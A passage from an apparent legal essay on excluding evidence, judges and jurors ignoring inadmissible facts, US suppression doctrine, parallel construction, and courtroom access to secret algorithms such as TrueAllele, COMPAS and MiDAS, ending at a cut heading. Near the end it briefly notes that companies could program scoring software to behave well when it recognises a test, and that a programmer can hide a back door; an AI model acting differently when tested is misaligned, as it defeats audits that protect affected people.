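|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Easy evidence only | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Difficult evidence only | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

If the judge excludes nothing, the juror relies on the easy evidence and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror does better by studying the difficult evidence than by guessing, and the error rate falls to 10%. This is consistent with Blackwell because the juror is worse off by their own measure, with a loss of 45 instead of 35. The benefit goes to everyone who depends on the verdict.

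Better evidence can also lead to worse verdicts in this model. If the easy evidence showed only whether the speed was below 10, it would be too weak to rely on alone, so the juror would study both pieces and never be wrong. Lester and colleagues infer that judges need broad discretion over what to exclude, because the right choice depends on all the other evidence in the case and no simple rule could determine it. They also prove that exclusion cannot help when each piece of evidence makes the others more valuable and no harder to study. For example, a missing finger and Japanese ancestry are each very weak evidence that an American belongs to the Yakuza, a Japanese crime syndicate whose members sometimes cut off a finger as a penance, but together they are somewhat stronger evidence.

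The model is a good answer to the claim that only irrational jurors could benefit from exclusion. It is less useful to a real judge, who would have to guess which evidence will tire the jurors and what they will do without it.

### Whether people can ignore what they have heard

Exclusion works best when the jury never hears the evidence. Sometimes a witness blurts it out, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. In a trial without a jury, the judge has to disregard the excluded evidence.

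Wistrich and colleagues tested judges at five training conferences by having them decide short written cases. Some judges received a version with extra information that they were legally required to ignore, and in several of the cases they first ruled on whether it was admissible. The right-hand column of the table covers only judges who had seen the information and had not ruled it admissible, except in the search case, where the judges were deciding admissibility itself.

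| Information the judge should have ignored | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| An injured man had demanded $10 million to settle | Average award $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A man suing over a promised film credit had told his lawyer he never asked for it | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
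| The sexual history of a woman who reported an assault | 49% convicted | 20% |
| An injured man's fraud conviction from 14 years earlier | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts about an offender that prosecutors had promised not to use | Sentence of 78 months | Average of 86 months |
| A car search without a warrant had turned up drugs and a murder weapon | 24% found enough grounds for a search | 28% |
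| A robbery suspect had confessed after police refused him a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The judges did badly at disregarding the evidence in most of these cases. Including those who ruled it admissible makes little difference, so leaving them out did not distort the comparison much. With them included, 8 of the 48 judges who read the sexual history convicted (17%), and 10 of the 36 who read the lawyer's conversation ruled for the man (28%). The result for the old fraud conviction is weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

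The judges seem to have ignored the results of the search and the unlawful confession. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that appeal courts are more likely to review such rulings, but say they would need more data to be sure. The experiments were also small. If knowing what the search found had changed the judges' rulings on it by 20 percentage points, the study would have had only a 57% chance of detecting the effect. The cases were also hypothetical, and it is easier to acquit a defendant in a hypothetical robbery case than in a real one.

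They recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes about privileged documents, and another try the case. This is good advice for secret evidence too. A judge who reads a classified file, rules it out and then decides the case without a jury may still be influenced by it, and the party who never saw the file cannot correct the impression it left.

Researchers have studied jurors much more. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch or read about a trial, some of them come across inadmissible evidence, and a judge tells them to ignore it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a small but consistent effect remained after jurors were told to ignore it.

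Compliance may improve when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, but the reason matters. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) recounts findings that instructions to ignore evidence against the defendant worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. Jurors who want to reach the right answer may see no point in ignoring evidence that is true. The content of the evidence also matters. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors successfully ignored ordinary items but not unusual ones.

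*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeal courts nevertheless keep treating the instruction to disregard evidence as an adequate safeguard. The research supports a more modest view, that the instruction is probably adequate for a dull fact in a strong case but not for a vivid fact in a close one.

### How an American court suppresses evidence

American lawyers use the term "suppression" for the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence. The Supreme Court has required it in federal prosecutions since 1914, but states could decide whether to require it in their own courts until *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Police in Cleveland, looking for a man they wanted to question about a bombing, forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house and waved a paper they said was a warrant. They found obscene books and pictures. Nobody produced a warrant at her trial, but the court convicted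 her of possessing the material. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and extended the exclusionary rule to every state, partly because other ways of controlling the police had failed.

A defendant who wants evidence suppressed normally files a motion before trial, and the judge works through these questions:

1. Did the police violate this defendant's own rights? In *United States v. Payner* (1980), investigators arranged the theft of a banker's briefcase and photographed its contents. The customer whom the papers incriminated could not object, because it was not his briefcase.
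2. Did the police carry out a search or seizure at all, in the constitutional sense?
3. If so, was it unlawful? When the police had no warrant, prosecutors usually have to justify the search.
4. Did the unlawful act lead to the evidence? The rule also covers indirect results, such as drugs that police find by following a map they seized illegally. Lawyers call these "fruit of the poisonous tree".
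5. Does an exception apply?

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, shows how different these questions can be. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones near the scene. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* describes the procedure. Google first gave the police anonymous data on every device within 150 metres over about an hour. The police then asked for more data on some of those devices, and finally for their users' names, which included Okello Chatrie's.

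The trial judge held that the warrant was unconstitutional. According to EFF, a digital rights group, she found that the government lacked grounds to suspect everyone in the area, which covered more than 70,000 square metres of a busy neighbourhood. But she allowed prosecutors to use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A deeply divided appeal court upheld her decision in 2025.

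The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the location records was a search, even though they covered a short period and belonged to a company. It told the appeal court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* notes that the majority expressly declined to consider good faith. Chatrie has won a point that matters to everyone who carries a phone, but seven years after the robbery he may still fail to get the evidence excluded.

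In another recent case, *Case v. Montana* (January 2026), the defendant failed at the third question. The justices unanimously held that police could enter his home without a warrant because the officers reasonably believed he had shot himself or was about to.

### The exceptions

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in California searched for drugs under a warrant that a judge had issued without enough evidence. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use what the police found, reasoning that exclusion cannot deter officers who reasonably trust a judge. This good-faith exception does not protect an officer who misled the judge or relied on an obviously defective warrant.

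*Herring v. United States* (2009) went further. An Alabama officer arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant listed in a neighbouring county's computer and found drugs and a gun. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but had not updated the computer. The Court admitted the evidence, by five votes to four, because the mistake was isolated negligence. It reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence. Recurring or systemic negligence is hard for a defendant to prove because doing so requires records of other people's cases.

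Under the independent source doctrine, prosecutors can use evidence that the police found unlawfully if the police also obtained it lawfully. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents broke into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and came back with a warrant. They had not told the issuing judge about the break-in. The Supreme Court held that the marijuana was admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway and nothing they saw inside had influenced the judge.

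**Inevitable discovery.** In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective unlawfully persuaded a murder suspect to lead him to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, and prosecutors showed that the searchers would probably have found the body. The Court admitted the evidence because excluding it would have left the police worse off than if they had obeyed the law.

Under the attenuation doctrine, courts can admit illegally obtained evidence if its link to the violation is too weak to justify exclusion. They consider how much time passed, whether something intervened, and how flagrant the violation was. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective unlawfully stopped Edward Strieff as he left a house where the detective suspected drug dealing. A check on Strieff's name revealed an old traffic warrant, so the detective arrested and searched him, and found drugs. Only minutes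 had passed, which favored exclusion, but the Supreme Court admitted the evidence by five votes to three. It held that the warrant sufficiently weakened the link between the stop and the drugs, and that the detective had merely been negligent.

*Strieff* is the least convincing of these decisions. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that American databases hold millions of outstanding warrants, mostly for minor offences. In a town where many people have warrants, an officer who stops somebody without a reason has a good chance of then finding a warrant. Inevitable discovery and independent source, by contrast, are meant to put the police in the position they would have been in without the violation. They are fair if the judge can work out what that position was, which requires an honest account of the investigation.

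### Canada and England

Canadian judges exclude unlawfully obtained evidence only if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Under *R v Grant* (2009), they weigh how serious the official misconduct was, how much it affected the accused's protected interests, and society's interest in having the case decided on its merits. Toronto police had unlawfully detained Donnohue Grant on a pavement, where he admitted to carrying a gun. The Supreme Court of Canada admitted the gun, mainly because the officers had made an understandable mistake about the law.

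On the same day, in *R v Harrison*, the court excluded 35 kilograms of cocaine. An officer had stopped a car without a proper reason and then given misleading evidence about why. The distinction between the two cases is sensible. It also gives police a reason to be truthful about a bad search, because it penalises an officer for misleading the court.

In England, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair. The judge considers how the police obtained the evidence, but the purpose is to keep the trial fair, not to discipline the police. In *R v Mason* (1987), police falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found the suspect's fingerprint on a piece of glass from an arson attack. He confessed, and the Court of Appeal held that the judge should have excluded the confession. But in *R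 v Khan* (1996), the House of Lords allowed a secret recording from a bug that police had planted on a private house without statutory authority. The recording was accurate and Khan could challenge its use, so the trial was fair even though the bugging had invaded his privacy.

### Evidence from torture

The ban on torture evidence keeps out false statements that people make to stop the pain, and it avoids rewarding torturers. In *A v Home Secretary (No 2)* (2005), seven judges in the House of Lords held unanimously that British courts may not admit such evidence, even when foreign officials carried out the torture without British help. The case concerned terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained partly on secret evidence.

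The judges divided four to three over what to do when nobody knows how a statement was obtained. They all accepted that a detainee who cannot see the evidence cannot prove that it came from torture, so he needs only to give a plausible reason for concern, and the tribunal must then investigate. The majority would exclude the statement only if the tribunal found that it more likely than not came from torture. Lord Bingham, in the minority, would also have excluded it if there was a real risk that it did. He thought the majority's test could never be met in practice, because foreign torturers do not provide British courts with records of what they did.

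If the tribunal put the chance of torture at 40%, the majority would let it use the statement and the minority would not. Lord Bingham had the better argument, since the government chose to rely on the foreign agency and is better placed than the detainee to ask questions. The European Court of Human Rights adopted a real-risk test in *El Haski v Belgium* (2012) for statements from countries whose courts offer no meaningful protection against torture evidence.

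### What exclusion costs and whether it deters

Critics of the American rule object that it frees guilty people because of police mistakes. Two studies from 1983 suggest that this is uncommon. Peter Nardulli examined about 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found that exclusion had prevented a conviction in fewer than 0.6% of them. Thomas Davies reviewed the available research and estimated that the rule prevented the conviction of between 0.6% and 2.35% of people arrested for felonies. For drug arrests, where the case often depends entirely on physical evidence, he estimated 2.8% to 7.1%.

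Davies also showed how the choice of denominator can exaggerate how often excluding evidence leads to lost cases. A federal study had reported that search problems accounted for 4.8% of the felony cases that California prosecutors turned down, but those cases made up only 0.8% of felony arrests. The Supreme Court cited Davies's estimates in *Leon* but correctly noted that small percentages can still mean a large number of freed felons.

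The rule's deterrent effect on unlawful searches is much harder to measure, because nobody records the searches that police decide not to make. Dallin Oaks reviewed the evidence in 1970, including police figures from Cincinnati before and after *Mapp*, and concluded that it neither proved nor disproved a deterrent effect.

In 2003, Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin used crime rates to study the question. About half the states had their own exclusionary rules before *Mapp*, so the decision changed the law only in the others. They estimated that it raised burglary in those states by 6.3%, robbery by 7.7% and assault by 18%. These estimates are uncertain because crime was rising quickly in the 1960s, and the states that had rejected the rule may have differed from the rest in other ways.

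If the estimates are right, they partly support the view that the rule disciplines the police. The small number of lost cases could hardly have caused such an increase directly, so the police must have changed their behaviour, perhaps by searching less. Some of the increase would then come from the police obeying the constitutional limits on searches, and any other effective way of enforcing those limits would have a similar effect.

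Police can also change their stories instead of their conduct. In 1968 law students at Columbia University studied New York drug arrests before and after *Mapp*. After the ruling, officers reported finding fewer drugs hidden on suspects and more that suspects had supposedly dropped on the ground, where police could lawfully pick them up. Some officers had probably changed their accounts so that courts would admit the evidence.

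### When the court never learns where the evidence came from

In parallel construction, officials build a second, lawful-looking route to evidence they already know about. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a call about a truck full of cocaine. A federal agent tells local police which truck to watch for, but not why. An officer follows the truck, stops it when the driver changes lanes without signalling, and brings a dog that smells the drugs. The police report starts with the lane change. American law allows a traffic stop for a real violation whatever the officer's motive, so the judge upholds the stop without considering whether the interception was legal.

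Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and phone records, and told agents to leave the unit's role out of their reports and testimony. In *Dark Side*, a 2018 report based on court records and interviews, Human Rights Watch found signs of similar methods at several agencies and suggested that officials might use them every day. It could not establish how often they were used, because when the concealment succeeds, a defence lawyer finds no trace of it in the file. Its evidence therefore comes disproportionately from cases in which the concealment failed.

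Prosecutors have also concealed the use of Section 702 surveillance from defendants. The law requires them to notify defendants when they use evidence obtained or derived from it. In 2012 the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court that they would, and the Court relied on this assurance in 2013 when it dismissed the challenge to the programme. But prosecutors had not been giving notice, and no defendant received it until October 2013.

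Parallel construction lets the police decide for themselves whether a search was lawful. Officials have a legitimate interest in protecting informants and surveillance methods, but they could tell the judge privately how they got the evidence. The judge could then protect the source while deciding whether the search was lawful, and might admit the evidence under one of the exceptions.

Suppression therefore depends on the judge knowing how officials obtained the evidence. The jury can safely go without this information because the judge has it. If the judge also gets a false account, the exclusionary rule protects nobody, and the officials who hide their methods most carefully may benefit most.

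Defendants can seldom correct this alone. The Supreme Court held in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) that they must make a substantial showing that an officer lied in a warrant application before they can get a hearing on it. A judge could instead order the government to state in writing whether any agency supplied a tip that led to the stop. The statement would have to come from the investigating agencies as well as the prosecutor, since agents sometimes hide the source from prosecutors too.

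## Examining secret algorithms in court

Even an honest prosecutor may be unable to explain evidence from a private company's software. Crime laboratories, sentencing courts and welfare agencies use programs whose code they have never seen, and the company that wrote the code usually calls it a trade secret. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) explain that a judge wants a specific reason to doubt the software before ordering access to it, but the challenger cannot give one without that access.

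### The trade secret claim

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In American civil cases, trade secrets have a limited privilege. The owner shows that disclosure would do harm, the other side shows that it needs the information, and the judge weighs the harm against the need. The judge usually requires disclosure under a protective order.

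In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court applied trade secret privilege to deny a murder defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The court did so partly because his expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, although these do not show whether the programmers implemented it correctly.

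The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking an idea, and a defendant is rarely a rival. A protective order can deal with the risk of a leak, so withholding the evidence altogether gives the owner more protection than trade secret law does.

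Vendors reply that a leak could destroy many years of investment, and that the experts who review code may also work for competitors. A judge can exclude an expert who does. Money can at least partly compensate a company for a leaked secret, but it cannot do the same for an exposed informant. The case for withholding code from the defence is therefore weaker than the case for withholding classified evidence, where American law at least makes the government risk losing its prosecution.

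### A secret score and a secret program

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores among other reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighted its factors and whom it had compared him with, but its owner, Northpointe, kept both secret.

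In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could see his scores, check the 21 entries about his criminal history, and read Northpointe's public guide. The court relied on a validation study from New York, although nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. It said a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and had not been validated for Wisconsin.

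A warning is a poor substitute for access to the algorithm. The judge learns to be careful with the score, but not whether it is too high or too low for someone like Loomis, or by how much.

A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite approach in *State v. Pickett* (2021), where prosecutors had used TrueAllele against a man accused of a fatal shooting. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence inspect the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only. The defence's expert would have been automatically liable for $1 million for a breach. The court found these terms so burdensome that they prevented meaningful review, and ordered access to the code, bug reports and records of changes under a protective order.

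The court was unimpressed by the published evidence for TrueAllele. Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the company's founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version in Pickett's case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited. Earlier courts had accepted the program largely by citing one another, so their agreement added little evidence that it was reliable.

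*Pickett* is still the exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which defendants had sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The three cases in which courts ordered disclosure were among the more recent, and in each the defence could point to errors that reviewers had found in similar software.

A judge can also protect the secret and refuse to let the institution rely on it, which gives the institution a reason to buy software that it can defend. Houston's school district decided which teachers to dismiss using scores that a company called SAS calculated with secret code. In 2017 a federal judge declined to order the company to disclose the code, but wrote that if such a policy denied teachers due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could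 not verify.

### What reviewers have found

The best-known discovery concerns the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program New York City's crime laboratory wrote to interpret mixed DNA samples. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city to give the code to the defence in a federal case. Reviewers for the defence found that the program left some locations on the genome out of its calculation when they carried little information. Nothing in the published method or documentation revealed this practice, which later work showed could overstate the evidence against a defendant.

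A court may still accept software evidence after a review finds a fault in the code. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered a review of the code in a police breath-testing device. The reviewers found a fault that could produce a wrong reading when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction and otherwise accepted the device as reliable. Too few independent reviews have been done to estimate how often forensic software contains serious errors, and people mostly hear about the reviews that find errors.

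### What to ask for, in order

A challenger should normally first request the material that is hardest to refuse, because each answer can provide a specific reason for the next request.

1. Inputs and outputs. These can reveal plain mistakes about a person. A tenant-screening program flagged Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man in Connecticut, over a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had already dropped, and the landlord's local staff saw only that it had found a record. One person's data cannot show whether the program treats similar people alike. For that, the challenger needs results for many people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, the company agreed to hand over data it had used to train part of its system, but that would not show which applicants the system rejected.
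2. Validation studies. A good study shows how often the software is wrong across many cases. The challenger should check who ran it, on which version and on what population. It cannot show that the software was right in this case, or rule out a fault in conditions that nobody tested. A missing study is informative too. Idaho officials had never tested the accuracy of a program that cut disabled people's care budgets, as they had to admit in court.
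3. A running copy. The challenger can give the program cases with known answers, or change one detail and see whether the result moves. It must be the version that made the decision. Testing does not explain why a result changed, and random tests easily miss a rare fault, just as the judge's random samples in *Merchant* could easily miss a single important document.
4. Source code and change logs. These can reveal choices that no tester would think to look for, such as the dropped DNA locations. Perlin said that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which at ten lines an hour would take more than eight years to read. Change logs and bug reports make the task smaller by directing reviewers to the parts that have caused trouble. Code may still not be enough to reproduce a result. The Houston teachers' expert had access to some of the code but could not recalculate a single score, because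 each score depended on data about every other teacher. Nor does the code show that the company ran that code on this case, a gap that proofs about hidden code try to fill.

The order of the steps can change with the case. If the company is about to replace its software, the challenger should first ask the judge to make the company keep the old version.

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges based on the fact that one kind of access can often replace another. The judge would first ask whether the challenger cannot prove the claim now but could with everything the company has. The judge would then compare the requested access with the least access that would reproduce the problem behind the lawsuit, measuring each by its benefit divided by its risk to the company. Finally, the company could offer an alternative that works equally well.

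The first and last steps are sensible, but the ratio can give bad answers, and a judge would have to invent the numbers for it. Suppose the least access has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, while the requested access has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 20. The request fails because its ratio is 5 and the ratio for the least access is 10, even though the requested access has a benefit that exceeds its risk by 80, compared with 9 for the least access.

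### The obstacles in *Cahoo*

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to decide, without human involvement, who had cheated on unemployment benefits. The program compared records and sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire. If they gave the wrong answer or did not reply within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the benefits, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds without a hearing. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

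Some of the claimants sued the contractors behind MiDAS in 2017, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. They met nearly every obstacle that a challenger can expect:

- The contractors called the program's decision rules trade secrets. The state agency cited privacy laws to withhold claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 people. The court rejected both arguments.
- The state's technology department said that compliance might cost more than $1 million. The agency proposed to open each record on a screen, print it and scan the printout, while lawyers on the other side said that one database query would produce the same data.
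- The agency ignored one set of demands for eight months and volunteered only 11 emails. Several contractor employees' mailboxes had disappeared, some of them after the agency was under instructions to preserve them.
- The judge barred the claimants' expert on algorithms. They had named him only to rebut the other side's experts, but the defendants had called mostly witnesses of fact, which left him little to rebut.

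*Cahoo* settled in 2023, with $180,000 going to the four remaining claimants. A separate state lawsuit produced $20 million for about 3,000 people. The *Cahoo* claimants won most of the arguments about access, but the most damaging fact about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, came from the state's review. An outside body with the power to obtain thousands of files can measure an error rate that no individual could establish.

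### Twenty million conversations

Logs of how people use a system can be as important as its code. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and it wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced those articles. Nearly a year later, it learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of the logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep every log it would otherwise delete. The two sides agreed to end that broad requirement in September.

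Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang confirmed the order in December 2025, and the district judge upheld it the next month.

Even if OpenAI was right about the percentage, there could be nearly 2,000 relevant conversations. A search by OpenAI would find articles that ChatGPT had copied word for word but could miss close paraphrases, and *The Times* would have to trust OpenAI's choice of search terms. Users still have a fair complaint, because they are not parties to the lawsuit and people type identifying details into chatbots. Removing names does not remove every clue to a user's identity, so the protective order matters too.

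The dispute over training data shows why it can be risky to let the data's owner run the inspection. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its data. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results vanished from one of the machines. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way they had used the system. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the file names and folders that made it usable. In a similar case against Meta, authors learned of unsearched company databases only because one document happened to link to them.

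### The European rule on trade secrets

Under European law, people have a right to information about an automated decision without having to sue over the decision itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, who had failed an automated credit check. CK asked how the check worked, and the company that ran it claimed trade secrecy.

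The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain, in terms CK could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A country may not settle the matter in advance with a general rule that trade secrets prevail.

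This is better than *Loomis*, because the company cannot keep the information from everyone simply by calling it secret. But the authority may have to judge a technical explanation with help only from the company, much as a judge may read a classified file with help only from the government. Technical staff of its own would reduce that problem. CK's right is also limited to an explanation and does not include a copy of the software.

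### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have considered extending the *Daubert* standard for expert witnesses to AI-generated evidence. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the program works.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Officials published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports critics' objections that the draft could cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft but decided not to advance it. According to Bloomberg Law's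 *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software use. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

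The revised draft is worth keeping for its explanatory note, which would have judges consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. That would make secrecy count against the party offering the evidence. But the rule would not have helped Loomis even in federal court, because the evidence rules do not apply to sentencing. It also would not cover cases like Pickett's, in which an expert presents the software's results.

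### Do challengers with evidence win?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal challenges to algorithms in 19 countries and compared their outcomes with how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the program's logic or comparable cases. Partial access could mean outputs alone, or patterns in data about many people.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Share of resolved cases won |
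|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |

The only people who won without access to the algorithm were those whom California's unemployment agency had locked out of their benefits, and they won through public pressure rather than evidence.

The large gap between the first row and the others does not show how much access helps, because judges may grant access more often when the claim is strong. Suppose access has no effect on outcomes, and that 100 strong claims win 90% of the time and 100 weak ones win 10% of the time. If judges grant access in 80 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, challengers with access will still win about 81% of their cases, and the rest only about 25%.

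Stewart acknowledges this problem and several related ones. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, people drop cases when the evidence shows no wrongdoing, and companies settle when the evidence looks bad for them. Stewart therefore presents the result as a description of where challenges fail, not as an estimate of what access would achieve.

How the study chose and classified cases makes the gap even harder to interpret. The sample includes consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000 from regulators' published enforcement actions, nearly all of which count as wins under the study's definition. Regulators can usually demand evidence, so these cases add wins to the rows with access. The study classified borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the software, and as no access if their claims stayed general, so strong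 claims were more likely to count as claims with access.

One researcher did all the coding. He recoded 50 cases after two weeks and gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but doesn't establish accuracy. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table, 13 in another and 14 in the full list. The study also counts *People v. Wakefield*, a TrueAllele case, as a win in which the code was disclosed, but Cen and colleagues report that New York's highest court upheld the evidence without disclosure.

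All six losses with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and infers that a challenger needs both evidence and a law that recognises the claim. The inference is sound, but these cases support it only weakly. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to a commentator whom Cen and colleagues cite, the only factual material about how the recommendation algorithm worked was one screenshot of a YouTube search, which is hardly full access. If all six cases belong in the first row, challengers won 1 of 17 cases without access and all 45 with full access. Correcting the error would then widen the gap in win rates without making it easier to interpret.

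Someone who sues over an algorithm and never sees any evidence will probably lose, and receiving a detailed explanation does not seem to help much. In four cases the challengers received such an explanation but no evidence, and they lost all four.

### Testing with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right to test the software before going to court. A person who received a harmful decision would have 30 days to ask for access to the version of the software that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the code. If a change that should not matter moved the score far enough, the person could appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

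The study gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring program scores at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She now has something specific to ask the employer about, and she got it without a lawyer or a protective order.

This would help with the problem that *Chubbs* illustrates, because a person could find a reason to doubt the algorithm without already having one. It also fits the European court's suggestion about different personal data, and improves on it by letting the affected person choose what to vary, since a company that picks the examples can leave out the embarrassing ones.

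But the result is hard to interpret. Maria's application also mentions 25 years of experience, which is impossible for someone who graduated in 2011 and started work afterwards. The program may be reacting to her age, to how recent her degree is, or to the contradiction she introduced.

A bigger problem is that people could find large effects by chance. The study estimates that about 8% of changes would move a score by at least 20 percentile points, and its proposed threshold is only 15. At that rate, a person who tried 50 unrelated changes would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that moved the score by 20 points or more. Nearly everyone could then appeal, and employers would learn to dismiss the appeals as meaningless. A regulator should specify most of the changes in advance and count a surprising result only if it appears again in other people's applications.

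Companies could also program their software to behave well when it recognises a test. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests and punish differences between test results and real decisions. Applicants could cheat too by pooling their attempts, since 100 of them would have 5,000. The proposal therefore requires people to go through licensed representatives or a regulator to access systems that detect fraud. That restriction is reasonable for a bank trying to stop thieves, but it would also have applied to MiDAS, which was a fraud detector. A claimant with direct access to MiDAS could have discovered in an afternoon that failing to answer a questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud.

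## Proving facts about a secret system without revealing it

Computer scientists have tools that can show which program made a decision, which source-code review cannot do. Some of these tools work without revealing the code.

### What reading and testing can miss

Experts overlook mistakes even in public code. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a dangerous flaw in widely used internet security software. It was in the public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it too. Reading the code also is not enough to predict how a program will behave, because the result can depend on the time of day or on which version of another program is installed. If a system learned its rule from data, the code may show only how it learned the rule.

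Testing has a different weakness, which is that it often cannot cover every input. A program that takes 40 yes-or-no answers has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, which would take 35 years to try at a thousand tests a second. A dishonest programmer can hide a back door that reacts to just one of them. Examining the code as well can reduce the number of tests needed. If reviewers can see from the code that a program treats every income above $50,000 alike, one test covers all of those incomes.

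Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Henry Rice later extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. People can still prove facts about particular programs, especially programs written with those proofs in mind. For this reason, Kroll and his co-authors want institutions to design systems for oversight from the start.

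AI has made code review much more productive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in old versions of four programs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it reviewed the code unaided and 20 when researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. When it tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, the same hint raised its score from 8 to 21. It may have memorized some of the bugs from its training data, but that would not explain why the hint helped so much. A court that orders a code review should therefore tell the reviewers which legal rule the code is supposed to follow.

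### Committing to a rule in advance

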